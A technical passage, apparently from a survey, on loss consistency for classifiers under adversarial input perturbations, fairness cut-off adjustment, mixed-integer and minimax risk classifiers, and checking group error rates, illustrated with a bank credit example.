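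The example is less artificial than the isolated point at the centre makes it look. A continuous function that varied between −0.001 and 0.001, with a dip at the centre, would do equally badly. A neural network could easily produce scores like that after correctly learning that the two classes are equally likely in some region.

Let $V$ be the share of inputs for which the model's decision changes somewhere within the attack radius. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (November 2026) proves that the adversarial error exceeds the lowest ordinary error by at most $V$ plus the model's excess ordinary error, and by at least half that sum. In the ball, $f_n$ has the lowest possible ordinary error, so the whole gap comes from $V = 1$.

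### From linear models to all convex losses

The first analysis, by Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, covered linear models. They fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, so moving an input by $\gamma$ changes its score by at most $\gamma$. A decision is then safe from attack only if its score has the correct sign and a magnitude greater than $\gamma$.

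If an applicant has an even chance of repaying and the attack has $\gamma = 0.1$, a score of 0 is wrong under attack whichever label turns up, so its expected adversarial loss is 1. A score of 0.5 is wrong only half the time. But the expected cross-entropy is 0.693 at a score of 0 and 0.724 at 0.5, so minimising cross-entropy leads to the worse score. No convex loss $\phi$ has a lower expected value at 0.5 than at 0, because the average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ is never below $\phi(0)$. Bao and colleagues concluded that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack, and they identified non-convex losses that are.

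Bao and colleagues also wrongly stated that calibration implies consistency. Awasthi and colleagues proved that for linear models no continuous function of the margin is consistent on every distribution, whether or not training uses the worst case over the attack. Bao and colleagues then rewrote their paper as a corrigendum, withdrawing the claim and correcting the definition of calibration and the simulations. They kept the main calibration results and added that convex losses can be calibrated if label probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 1/2.

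In one simulation by Awasthi and colleagues, inputs lie on a circle of radius 1. The right half is positive and the left half negative, except that a quarter of the labels in the upper left quadrant are wrong. The attack radius is 0.71, which leaves any linear classifier through the centre vulnerable on half the circle. The best such classifier points at 45 degrees and has an adversarial error of 50.0%. Its vulnerable half includes the whole noisy quadrant, where every example counts as an error whatever its label. Training on the hinge, ramp, sigmoid or logistic loss gave a direction of about 8 degrees and an error of 52.6%, even though the ramp and sigmoid losses were calibrated.

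On a second dataset, a linear classifier could achieve zero adversarial error, but minimising the same four losses gave errors of 7% to 8%. Minimising a ramp loss with a suitable width reached zero. These failures are partly due to the restriction to linear models, which can also break consistency when there is no adversary.

Meunier and colleagues removed that restriction and found that convex losses still fail. The ordinary sigmoid loss also fails, because its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ always add up to 1, so a score of 0 is as good as any other when $\eta = 1/2$. They suggested shifting the sigmoid to the right and proved that the shifted version is calibrated, but they couldn't prove that it is consistent.

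They also objected to how earlier papers count a score of exactly zero. If zero is wrong for both labels, even ordinary training on a convex loss fails for a single input with evenly split labels, because the best score is zero, which always counts as an error. The results here avoid this by treating zero as a refusal.

### Which losses work on every distribution

Frank and Niles-Weed settled the question for losses that are continuous, never increase with the margin and approach zero for large margins. Such a loss is adversarially consistent on every distribution exactly when

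$$\inf_{\alpha}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\phi(\alpha) + \phi(-\alpha)\big) < \phi(0).$$

When both labels are equally likely, committing to one of them must give a lower expected loss than a score of zero.

| Loss | $\phi(0)$ | Lowest average of $\phi(\alpha)$ and $\phi(-\alpha)$ | Consistent on every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 | no |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | no |
| Sigmoid | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
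| Ramp ($\rho$-margin) | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | yes |

The $\rho$-margin loss is the ramp introduced earlier. The models $f_n$ have a worst-case ramp loss of 1 in the ball, while a model that gives everyone a score of $\rho$ has a loss of 1/2. Minimising the ramp loss therefore rules out the models $f_n$, which minimising cross-entropy allows.

The proof depends on a minimax theorem. By this theorem, the lowest adversarial error equals the lowest ordinary error on the most damaging version of the data that the attack can produce by moving each input at most $\varepsilon$. The same holds for the surrogate risk. An optimal attack therefore reduces the adversarial problem to an ordinary one on the moved data, where the argument for single inputs applies again.

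Near the minimum, the loss at each moved input has to be almost as high as the highest loss within the attack's reach. But if the scores there are close to zero, a right decision and a wrong one can have nearly the same loss. The condition prevents this by requiring every score within some fixed distance of zero to have a loss at least a fixed amount higher than that of the best score.

A loss that passes this test may be hard to minimise. The theorem concerns models that approach the minimum, and gradient descent may not find such models when the loss is non-convex. It is least likely to find them for the ramp, which is flat wherever the decision is wrong.

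Another option is to keep a convex loss and choose the cut-off after training. In the ball, any cut-off outside the range from $-1/n$ to $1/n$ makes the decision constant and lowers the adversarial error to 1/2. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* proves a bound for convex losses when the cut-off is free to vary. An engineer with a two-class problem can try this without retraining by comparing adversarial error at several cut-offs on held-out data.

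### When cross-entropy is consistent anyway

The ball is an unusual distribution, and minimising adversarial cross-entropy reaches the lowest adversarial error on many others. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) covers data with a probability density, which excludes distributions that put positive probability on a single point. It shows that a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary training is adversarially consistent on such data exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier, the one with the lowest adversarial error, is unique up to degeneracy.

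The last phrase allows for differences that have no effect under attack. For example, people might live on a strip of land from −1 to 1. Defaulters make up 10% of the population and live within 1/4 of the centre, with repayers on both sides of them. The attack can move anyone by 1/8. Accepting everyone gives an adversarial error of 10%, the lowest possible.

If we now mark any part of the stretch from −1/8 to 1/8 as "refuse", the adversarial error stays at 10%, however irregular the marked area is. Repayers are too far away for the attack to push them into that area, and the attack can move the defaulters there out of it. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) uses this example to introduce degenerate sets, regions where the decision can change freely without affecting the adversarial error.

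Two best classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every classifier "between" them is also a best classifier. A classifier is between them if it accepts every input that both accept and refuses every input that both refuse. In the ball, accepting every input and refusing every input are both best, with errors of 1/2. Accepting every input except the centre is between them but has an error of 1. The best classifier is not unique up to degeneracy, so minimising adversarial cross-entropy does not guarantee the lowest adversarial error.

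Equivalently, the best classifier is unique up to degeneracy if some optimal attack leaves no share of the moved data with evenly split labels. Suppose defaulters have an average credit score of 600 and repayers 680, with normal distributions of the same width and equal numbers in each class. An attack that can shift scores by 40 points can move both averages to 640, so that the distributions coincide and each score is equally likely to belong to a defaulter or a repayer. An attack limited to smaller shifts can't do this, and cross-entropy is consistent. If the two distributions had the same average but different widths, cross-entropy would be consistent for attacks of any size.

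Clean labels in the original data don't guarantee that the best adversarial classifier is unique. If all defaulters scored between 600 and 605 and all repayers between 680 and 685, an attack of 40 points could still make their scores overlap. There is also a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every attack radius, however small, even though the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique. Frank's method for finding all the best classifiers works only in one dimension, so nobody can use it to test for uniqueness on photographs.

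For photographs, an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy may be enough. If the lowest adversarial error is zero, any loss that is consistent in ordinary training is also adversarially consistent. People still recognise CIFAR-10 photographs after changes of 8/255, so the lowest adversarial error there is presumably close to zero. Even if it were 1%, a two-class model with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy would have an adversarial error of at most about 8%, because worst-case cross-entropy, measured in bits, is an upper bound on adversarial error.

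Awasthi and colleagues suggest that poorly chosen surrogates may help explain why robust accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy. For flexible networks on clean images, the main causes seem more likely to be limited data, inexact attacks and incomplete optimisation.

### How quickly the adversarial error falls

Consistency says nothing about a model that is merely close to the minimum. Frank supplies bounds for that case in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*. Suppose that in the data produced by some optimal attack on the surrogate, $\eta$ is always at least $\beta$ away from 1/2. With $H(\eta)$ for the lowest expected surrogate loss at an input, as before, the excess adversarial error is at most

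$$\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{\phi(0) - H\!\left(\tfrac12-\beta\right)}$$

times the excess adversarial surrogate risk. Losses that are consistent on every distribution can use $\beta = 0$, so their factors don't depend on the data.

| Loss | Data | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | any | 5.24 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 0.1 | any | 105 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 1 | any | 11.3 |
| Sigmoid shifted by 2 | any | 6.9 |
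| Cross-entropy | 25% or 75% positive after the attack | 20.0 |
| Cross-entropy | lowest adversarial error is zero | 1.44 |

The last row comes from a separate theorem and has a factor of $1/\phi(0)$. Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved a factor of 1 for the ramp. Their proof uses the facts that the lowest adversarial ramp risk equals the lowest adversarial error and that the ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss. Subtracting the common minimum from both sides gives the bound. Frank's general factor is therefore more than five times too large for the ramp, and it may be loose for other losses too.

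A larger shift improves the sigmoid's factor but makes its slope shallower. Raising the shift from 1 to 5 lowers the factor only from 11.3 to 5.3, but reduces the size of the slope at a score of 0 from 0.197 to 0.007.

The factor of 20 applies when low-scoring applicants repay 25% of the time, high-scoring applicants repay 75% of the time, and the gap between their scores is too wide for the attack to close. In that case, an excess worst-case cross-entropy of 0.01 allows up to 20 percentage points of excess adversarial error. Without an adversary, Zhong's bound for the same probabilities has a factor of 3.8.

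If the attacked data contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 1/2, no linear bound for cross-entropy follows from this theorem. Frank proves a weaker one that holds whenever the best classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Let $Q(u)$ be the share of the attacked data with $\eta$ within $u$ of 1/2, or the smallest concave function above that share if it isn't concave. With $\psi$ from the ordinary calibration bound and $u = \psi^{-1}(\text{excess surrogate risk}/6)$, the excess adversarial error for small $u$ is at most

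$$6u + 6\sqrt{2e\,Q(u)\,\ln\frac{1}{2Q(u)}}.$$

In the credit-score example, suppose both distributions have a standard deviation of 60 and the attack shifts scores by 10 points. To guarantee at most 10 percentage points of excess adversarial error, the excess cross-entropy must be below about $7\times10^{-12}$. Without an attack, the ordinary calibration bound gives the same guarantee when the excess cross-entropy is below 0.005. The adversarial bound proves that the error converges, but its threshold is too small to be useful for deciding when to stop training. Frank attributes the factor of 6 to the method of proof and leaves open how far the bounds can be improved.

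### Restricted models

These positive results assume that the learner can choose any function. For a restricted class $\mathcal{H}$, the natural tool is an adversarial version of the $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound, which includes a minimizability gap for each loss. An adversary can make these gaps large even when the class contains every function.

The earlier example, with defaulters between 600 and 605, repayers between 680 and 685, and an attack of 40 points, shows why. A learner that could pick a different model for each applicant would make no errors, because it could refuse every defaulter and accept every repayer whatever the attack changed. A single model has an adversarial error of at least 1/2. The gap is therefore 1/2 for the 0-1 loss, and it is 0.693 for cross-entropy. A bound that includes gaps this large can be correct and still allow almost any error.

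Mao, Mohri and Zhong proved a bound of this kind in 2023 for a variant of the ramp loss. Zhong also covers adversarial losses, including smooth adversarial comp-sum losses. Awasthi and colleagues proved consistency for the ramp loss with certain generalised linear models and one-layer networks, but only if some model in the class has zero adversarial error and the surrogate reaches its unrestricted minimum within the class. It is an open question whether Frank's bounds could improve the adversarial $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bounds.

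*Mind the Gap* (2026) suggests that progress may be difficult, though it studies a different problem, learning to rank pairs of answers by preference. It considers classes of models in which nearby inputs must have similar scores. If two answers are close enough together, every model in the class gives them almost the same score. A model that scores everything 0 then has nearly the lowest surrogate loss, but its ranking error is 1 because the paper counts ties as errors. Any $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound that holds for all distributions is therefore vacuous for such a class. This resembles the ball, where scores near zero also give a low surrogate loss but a high true loss, but the theorem doesn't cover attacks on inputs. No 2026 result seems to give a useful adversarial bound for cross-entropy on ordinary deep networks.

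### More classes, inexact attacks and different losses

The consistency theorems of Meunier, Frank and Niles-Weed all concern classification with two classes. Other researchers have extended some of the underlying minimax theorems to more classes, but proving consistency requires more than a minimax theorem.

With two classes, exact margin attacks and exact cross-entropy attacks are the same, so the theorems cover both. With more classes, the two attacks can differ, and the theory doesn't show whether training with BETA's margin attacks approaches the lowest adversarial error.

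If the adversary maximised the 0-1 loss itself, the surrogate risk would not be well defined without a rule for breaking ties. All changes that cause an error give the same 0-1 loss, and if no change causes an error, all changes are tied. The learner's cross-entropy can still differ between tied changes, so it depends on which one the adversary picks.

The theorems also assume that the attack finds the true maximum, so their guarantees may not hold when gradient masking causes the attack to miss it. Finally, the bounds take the excess surrogate risk over the whole population as given. In the adversarial setting, it is still not known how much data a learner needs to make that excess small, or how this depends on the surrogate.

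## Methods that keep the 0-1 loss

Some methods never replace the 0-1 loss with cross-entropy, or replace it only in a step where this does little harm. A bank can train its score on cross-entropy and then choose each group's cut-off by counting the resulting decisions. If it has little data and a linear model, it can instead use an exact solver to optimize those counts directly. Another method is to formulate training as a game in which the adversary chooses among entire data distributions, which makes the problem convex even with the 0-1 loss.

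### Choosing cut-offs by counting

Hardt and colleagues do not change training but adjust the cut-offs afterwards. Suppose a bank tests a trained score on sixteen new applicants, with R marking those who would repay and D those who would default.

| Group | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| A | 2.5 R, 1.8 R, 0.9 R, −0.2 D, −0.6 D, −0.9 R, −1.5 D, −2.2 D |
| B | 1.6 R, 0.7 R, −0.1 D, −0.3 D, −0.5 R, −0.8 D, −1.1 D, −2.0 R |

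With a cut-off of 0 for everyone, the bank makes three errors. It accepts three of the four repayers in group A but only two of the four in group B. Equal opportunity requires the bank to accept the same share of repayers in both groups, so for each possible share, the bank finds the fewest errors it can make in each group.

| Share of repayers accepted | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
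| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The bank can equalise the two groups' shares in two ways, each of which adds one error. Raising group A's cut-off to 1 gives both groups a share of 1/2, and all four errors are then repayers who are refused loans. Lowering group B's cut-off to −0.6 gives both a share of 3/4, but two of the four errors are then loans to defaulters. A lender that loses more on a default than on refusing a repayer would raise A's cut-off, which satisfies equal opportunity without any additional loans to group B.

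The bank can search for the best shared true positive rate without a gradient, by trying different values. If higher scores reliably mean better odds of repayment, the lowest cost achievable at each rate is a convex function of the rate, so ternary search can find the minimum. It compares the costs at two interior points, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats.

Equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. One fixed cut-off per group often can't match both rates, so Hardt and colleagues may give a group two cut-offs. The bank accepts everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one and decides at random for those in between.

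Exact equality can be impossible in a small sample. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two people in one group and three in the other, the same numbers as the repayers among the original eight loan applicants. With fixed decisions, the two groups' shares can then match only at 0 or 1.

### Why separate cut-offs can be optimal

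Suppose the score is the true probability of repayment, $\eta$, given everything the bank knows, including the group. To accept a given share of a group's repayers with as few defaulters as possible, the bank should accept people from the highest $\eta$ to the lowest. The best rule for equal opportunity is therefore a cut-off on $\eta$ in each group.

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, give the cut-offs for approximate fairness. Let $\pi$ be the share of applicants who repay, $\rho$ the share of repayers who belong to group A, and $\lambda$ the weight on A's lead in true positive rates. When both kinds of error cost the same, the best rule accepts applicants with

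$$\eta > \frac{1/2}{1-\lambda(1-\rho)/\pi}\ \text{ in group A,} \qquad \eta > \frac{1/2}{1+\lambda\rho/\pi}\ \text{ in group B,}$$

provided that both denominators are positive. With $\pi = \rho = 1/2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the cut-offs are 0.56 and 0.45. The bank can change $\lambda$ without retraining the model.

Hardt and colleagues prove more generally that, for any criterion that depends only on the decisions, outcomes and groups, some optimal rule needs only $\eta$ and the group, though it may have to randomise. Suppose a rule uses all of an applicant's features. A second rule can draw a random person from the same group with the same $\eta$ and apply the first rule to that person's features. The outcome depends on the features only through $\eta$ and the group, so both rules have the same error rate and group rates.

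Cross-entropy suits this method because the model only has to estimate probabilities, and the true probabilities minimise cross-entropy. The estimates don't have to be perfect. Suppose that, for each group and outcome, the share of people whose score is above any given cut-off is within $d$ of the share whose true probability is above it. The best cut-offs on the model's score then give an error rate within $2\sqrt{2}\,d$ of the optimum. If $d = 0.02$, that is within 5.7 percentage points.

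*Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) extends the theory to more than two groups and to criteria such as equal accuracy. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that adjusted thresholds remain optimal with several sensitive features.

If the bank doesn't know an applicant's group when it decides, it can't use group cut-offs. Menon and Williamson suggest training a second model to predict the group from the other features. For demographic parity, the bank combines the two models' probabilities in the fairness-aware discriminant described earlier. On a German credit dataset with age as the sensitive feature, this was generally competitive with the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, and had lower error at the stricter fairness levels.

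### When the score has lost information

Adjusting cut-offs can't restore information that training discarded. In an example from Woodworth and colleagues, half of all applicants repay. Group membership predicts repayment with accuracy $1-\epsilon$, and one other feature predicts it with accuracy $1-2\epsilon$. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the accuracies are 90% and 80%, and the two predictors err independently.

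The classifier with the lowest 0-1 loss uses only the group. Everyone in a group then gets the same score, so the bank can satisfy equalised odds only by treating all applicants alike, which gives an error rate of 50%. A classifier that used only the other feature would have satisfied equalised odds with an error rate of 20%. Training on the hinge loss fails in the same way.

A flexible model trained on cross-entropy avoids the problem. In the group that usually repays, it predicts a repayment probability of 0.97 for people whose other feature is favorable and 0.69 for the rest. In the other group, the probabilities are 0.31 and 0.03 respectively. Cut-offs of 0.8 for the first group and 0.2 for the second therefore recover the 20% rule. In this example, training on the 0-1 loss does worse than training on cross-entropy.

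The advantage disappears if the model is too simple. If a scorecard may use only one feature, even training on squared loss selects the group as that feature, and no later adjustment does better than chance. Woodworth and colleagues conclude that, in general, training itself has to account for fairness. They propose constraining the model during training and then correcting it on fresh data, but they prove that finding the best constrained classifier is computationally hard.

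### A comparison of 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether these failures occur in practice. They used five US census tasks, of 0.6 to 2.3 million rows each, and a smaller medical survey. On each dataset they trained 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 random settings for each. The fairness methods included the reductions method and FairGBM, which Cruz helped develop. They repeated the census experiments with two racial groups instead of four, for a total of 11,000 models.

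A model trained for fairness is hard to compare with an ordinary one, because it usually has lower accuracy and smaller gaps between groups. Cruz and Hardt therefore "unprocessed" each model by choosing the cut-off for each group that maximised accuracy, regardless of fairness. The resulting accuracy measures how good the model's underlying score is. They picked the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy on validation data, then adjusted its cut-offs to meet equalised odds with different amounts of slack.

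A linear programme finds the adjusted cut-offs. It selects a mixture of cut-offs for each group to minimise the overall error while keeping the gaps within the permitted slack. For the sixteen applicants above, allowing a gap of 0.1 in true positive rates lowers the expected number of errors from 4 to 3.6.

On every dataset, this one model, once adjusted, matched or beat all the other models at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The adjustment takes little computation, whereas the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as ordinary boosting. The method corrected large violations as well as small ones. On the census income task with four groups, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 percentage points before adjustment.

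This is strong evidence for trying cut-offs first on tabular data, but fairness methods can still be useful. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate score came from a model trained with one. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain why some fairness methods improved accuracy. They didn't test images or text, where probabilities may be less accurate. Their cut-offs also depend on race, which many US lenders couldn't use.

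### Exact optimisation with integer variables

A mixed-integer programme minimises the number of errors directly. Give each applicant a variable $a_i$ that is 1 if the bank accepts and 0 if it refuses. For a linear score $f_\theta$, two constraints tie the variable to the decision:

$$\gamma - M(1-a_i) \ \le\ f_\theta(x_i)\ \le\ M a_i.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a tiny positive number and $M$ is larger than any score the model may give. The score must be at least $\gamma$ when $a_i = 1$ and at most zero when $a_i = 0$. Applicant $i$ adds $1-a_i$ to the error count if they repay and $a_i$ if they default. Error rates, acceptance rates and true positive rates are therefore all linear in these variables, so the bank can impose its fairness limits directly instead of using a proxy.

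The solver usually works by branch and bound. It first lets each $a_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear programme whose optimal value is a lower bound on the error. It then branches by fixing one $a_i$ at 0 or 1, solves again, and discards any branch whose lower bound is higher than the error of the best classifier found so far.

The early bounds can be nearly useless. With $M = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a model that scores everyone 0 allows $a_i = 0.999$ for every repayer and $a_i = 0$ for every defaulter. The lower bound is then at most 0.1%, however hard the data are to classify. The solver has to fix many variables before the bound improves, and in the worst case the number of branches doubles with each applicant.

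Song and colleagues cite fairness work from 2016 and 2025 that uses mixed-integer programming, but say this approach takes a lot of computation and is hard to scale to large datasets. It is most plausible for a simple scorecard and a small dataset. Even if the bank stops the solver early, it gets the best scorecard found so far and a lower bound on the training error of every other scorecard, which gradient descent doesn't provide. The bound covers only the training data, so a scorecard with the fewest possible training errors can still do badly on new applicants.

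### Letting the adversary choose the data distribution

Minimax risk classifiers make the 0-1 loss tractable by changing the problem. Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2020), in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees*, let the adversary choose any distribution of inputs and labels that roughly matches certain averages in the training data. The learner chooses $h(y\mid x)$, the probability of assigning class $y$ to input $x$. The game is

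$$\min_h\ \max_{p\in\mathcal U}\ \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\big(1-h(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution whose average of each feature $\Phi_j(x,y)$ is within a tolerance $\epsilon_j$ of the training average $\tau_j$.

The learner chooses probabilities directly, and the expected 0-1 loss is linear in $h$ for a fixed $p$ and linear in $p$ for a fixed $h$. Both players choose from convex sets, so a minimax theorem applies, even though the 0-1 loss isn't convex in the parameters of a model that makes fixed decisions. This doesn't contradict the hardness results for linear classifiers, because the learner isn't looking for the fixed classifier with the fewest training errors.

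For example, suppose each applicant has one feature $x$ between −1 and 1. The average of $xy$ in the training data is 0.6, and the adversary must keep it within 0.1 of that value. If the bank accepts everyone with $x > 0$, the adversary can make every applicant a repayer, half with $x = 1$ and half with $x = 0$. The average of $xy$ is then 0.5, which is allowed, and the bank wrongly refuses the half with $x = 0$.

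Suppose the bank accepts each applicant with probability $(1+x)/2$. Its chance of error is $(1-xy)/2$, so its error rate depends only on the average of $xy$. The adversary can't raise the error rate above 25%. No other rule has a better worst case, because the adversary could set $x$ to 1 and −1 equally often, matching the label 75% of the time.

In general, the learner can find the best rule by solving a convex problem with one weight $\mu_j$ per feature, as Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald (2022) show in *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss*:

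$$\min_\mu\ 1 - \sum_j \tau_j\mu_j + \varphi(\mu) + \sum_j \epsilon_j|\mu_j|.$$

The function $\varphi(\mu)$ is the smallest number for which, at every input, the positive parts of $\sum_j \mu_j\Phi_j(x,y) - \varphi(\mu)$ sum to at most 1 over the classes. Each class's probability is its positive part plus a share of whatever is needed to bring the total to 1. In the example, $\mu = 1/2$ and $\varphi = -1/2$, and the minimum is 0.25. The method optimizes over every possible rule, but the solution still depends on a weighted sum of the chosen features.

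### An error bound from training

The minimum of this convex problem is also an upper bound on the error rate for every distribution in $\mathcal U$. If the tolerances are wide enough for $\mathcal U$ to contain the true distribution with 95% probability, the bound holds for new data with at least 95% probability. A second convex problem gives a lower bound. In the example, the average of $xy$ is at most 0.7, so the error rate is between 15% and 25%.

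Tolerances large enough to guarantee the upper bound can make it loose. With 100 features between −1 and 1, two classes and 10,000 examples, one formula from Mazuelas and colleagues gives a tolerance of 0.042 for each average. If the absolute values of the weights add up to 5, the tolerances add 21 percentage points to the bound. Mazuelas and colleagues explain that smaller tolerances can be better for training, and that the bank can still use the larger ones to calculate a guaranteed bound for the finished classifier.

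Always choosing the most probable class at most doubles the error rate. In the example, it doubles the worst case from 25% to 50%. A bank that doesn't want to randomise can calculate a separate bound for the fixed rule.

Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, had already solved a similar game in which the adversary has to keep the training inputs and can change only how labels relate to them. With two classes, the solution is the linear model that minimises the average of

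$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{1-m}{2},\ -m\right), \qquad m = y f_\theta(x).$$

Solving Farnia and Tse's game with the 0-1 loss can be the same as ordinary training on a convex surrogate much like the hinge loss. However, the game keeps the training inputs fixed, which excludes the true distribution, so it doesn't give the error bound that Mazuelas and colleagues obtain.

The experiments support these methods but do not show a large gain in accuracy. Farnia and Tse report that their classifier can outperform support vector machines. In the 2020 paper, minimax risk classifiers were competitive with leading methods on benchmark datasets. The later paper reports accurate classification with tight bounds, and finds that a fairly small set of inputs is enough to solve the training problem accurately. The main reason to use the method is the error bound. The features can also come from the last layer of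 a neural network, but that network still has to be trained, usually on cross-entropy.

### Group weights and perturbed inputs

If the bank knows each applicant's group, it can choose the cut-off with the fewest errors for each group. Those cut-offs minimise the weighted error for every choice of group weights, so an adversary that reweights groups has no effect on them. This doesn't help if the score ranks people badly within a group. It also doesn't work for the bird photographs, where the groups depend on the label to be predicted. Cut-offs also can't repair a score that changes a lot when the input changes slightly.

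A mixed-integer programme can minimise the worst-group error by minimising an added variable that must be at least as large as every group's error rate. For a linear model, it can also handle perturbed inputs. If an attack can change each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, the worst attack lowers the correct class's margin by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which linear constraints can express. Neither addition makes the programme practical for a large neural network.

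Minimax risk classifiers can account for perturbed inputs by widening their tolerances. If an attack changes each feature $\Phi_j$ by at most $\nu_j$, the feature's average also changes by at most $\nu_j$, so adding $\nu_j$ to the tolerance keeps the upper bound valid. In the one-feature example, an attack that moves $x$ by up to 0.1 raises the bound from 25% to 30%. For neural-network features, a small change in pixels can produce a large $\nu_j$ and make the bound useless. Weighting the groups also keeps the game convex, because the expected error remains linear for each player when the groups' distributions are mixed. However, the bank would need separate feature averages for every group.

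## Checking a trained model against the true objective

A bank can't decide whether to use a trained model from the training log alone, because the log mostly records cross-entropy and smooth constraints instead of 0-1 error rates. Before training starts, the bank should write down its limits on error rates and on the gaps in error rates between groups. It should also split its data into a training set for fitting models, a validation set for choosing between them, and a test set, used only once, for deciding whether to accept the chosen model.

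### Counting decisions at the deployed cut-off

The final check should cover the whole system that will make the decisions, including its cut-off, any rounding of scores and the rule for ties. For each group, the bank calculates the rates of wrong decisions, acceptances, and acceptances among people who repaid, and records how many people each rate is based on.

Average probabilities cannot replace these counts, for the same reason that smooth fairness penalties can mislead. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proves that the gap between groups in average probabilities can differ from the gap in decisions by almost 100 percentage points, and that no constant scaling factor corrects the difference.

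A high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), one model had an average accuracy of 89.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 18.5%. A worst-group figure can also mislead if it covers only one kind of error. WILDS, a collection of benchmarks, uses the lowest accuracy on any combination of group and label. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), which studies prompts for language models that classify text, notes that a prompt can raise this score while greatly reducing accuracy on the other label. On CivilComments, the score mostly tracks how often the model answers "toxic". The paper instead averages each group's accuracy on the two labels and scores a prompt by the lowest of these averages.

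### Choosing by error and violation together

The bank should choose learning rates, penalties and checkpoints by the same counts, on validation data. With a fairness limit there are two numbers to compare, and the model with the lowest error rarely has the smallest violation. The rank rule that Cotter and colleagues use for saved models, described earlier, works for any list of candidates $\beta$:

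$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\ \max\big\{\text{LossRank}(\beta),\ \text{ViolationRank}(\beta)\big\}.$$

Rank 1 is best, and ties go to the candidate with the lower loss. No other candidate can be better than the chosen one on both measures, because it would have a lower rank on each and would have been chosen instead.

Suppose no group's acceptance rate may exceed the overall rate by more than five percentage points, and the bank uses the error rate as the loss.

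| Model | Error | Largest violation (points) | Ranks | Worse rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.0% | 6.0 | 1, 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 14.3% | 2.5 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 14.6% | 0.8 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 15.0% | −0.5 | 4, 2 | 4 |
| 5 (refuses everyone) | 24.0% | −5.0 | 5, 1 | 5 |

The rule picks model 3, which breaks the limit, although model 4 meets it with 0.4 points more error. The choice also depends on which other models are in the list. Without the useless model 5, models 2 and 3 tie and the rule picks model 2, whose violation is three times as large as model 3's. Cotter and colleagues tried several such rules and found none perfect. Their rule is reasonable when the limit is a target. If the limit is a legal requirement, the bank should discard every model that breaks it and choose the one with the lowest error from the rest.

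Choosing a model by worst-group error requires group labels, even if training doesn't. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the best checkpoint for every method it compares, including those that train without group labels. A bank with no group labels shouldn't expect to match these results.

When there are many groups, accuracy on the single worst one is a noisy measure to tune on. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) instead tuned models on the average accuracy of the three worst groups, and got better worst-group accuracy on test data. In one of its more varied settings, even tuning on ordinary accuracy did slightly better than tuning on the worst group.

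Choosing the best of many models also makes the winner look better than it is, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose 20 models each have a true error rate of 10% for a group, are tested on the same 50 people from it, and make independent mistakes. The lowest measured error rate will be about 3% on average. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares formal corrections for randomised experiments and warns that some are so conservative that they lead managers to turn down a beneficial option.

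A fresh test set avoids the problem. The bank needs one even if it has set the multipliers on validation data, because a model can still overfit to that data, as Cotter and colleagues acknowledge. If the bank has too few records for separate training, validation and test sets, it can split them repeatedly and average the results. *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* (2025) derives confidence intervals for accuracy and fairness measures in this case.

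### The precision of one group's error rate

If a group has $n$ test examples and a measured error rate $\hat e$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\hat e(1-\hat e)/n}$. For 50 people and an error rate of 10%, this is 4.2 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, runs from 1.7% to 18.3%, but it is unreliable for small groups. For example, if the model makes no mistakes on 50 people, the interval has zero width.

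The Wilson interval is a better default:

$$\frac{\hat e + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat e(1-\hat e)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%.$$

With no mistakes on 50 people, it runs from 0 to 7.1%. The table gives the interval for a measured error rate of 10%.

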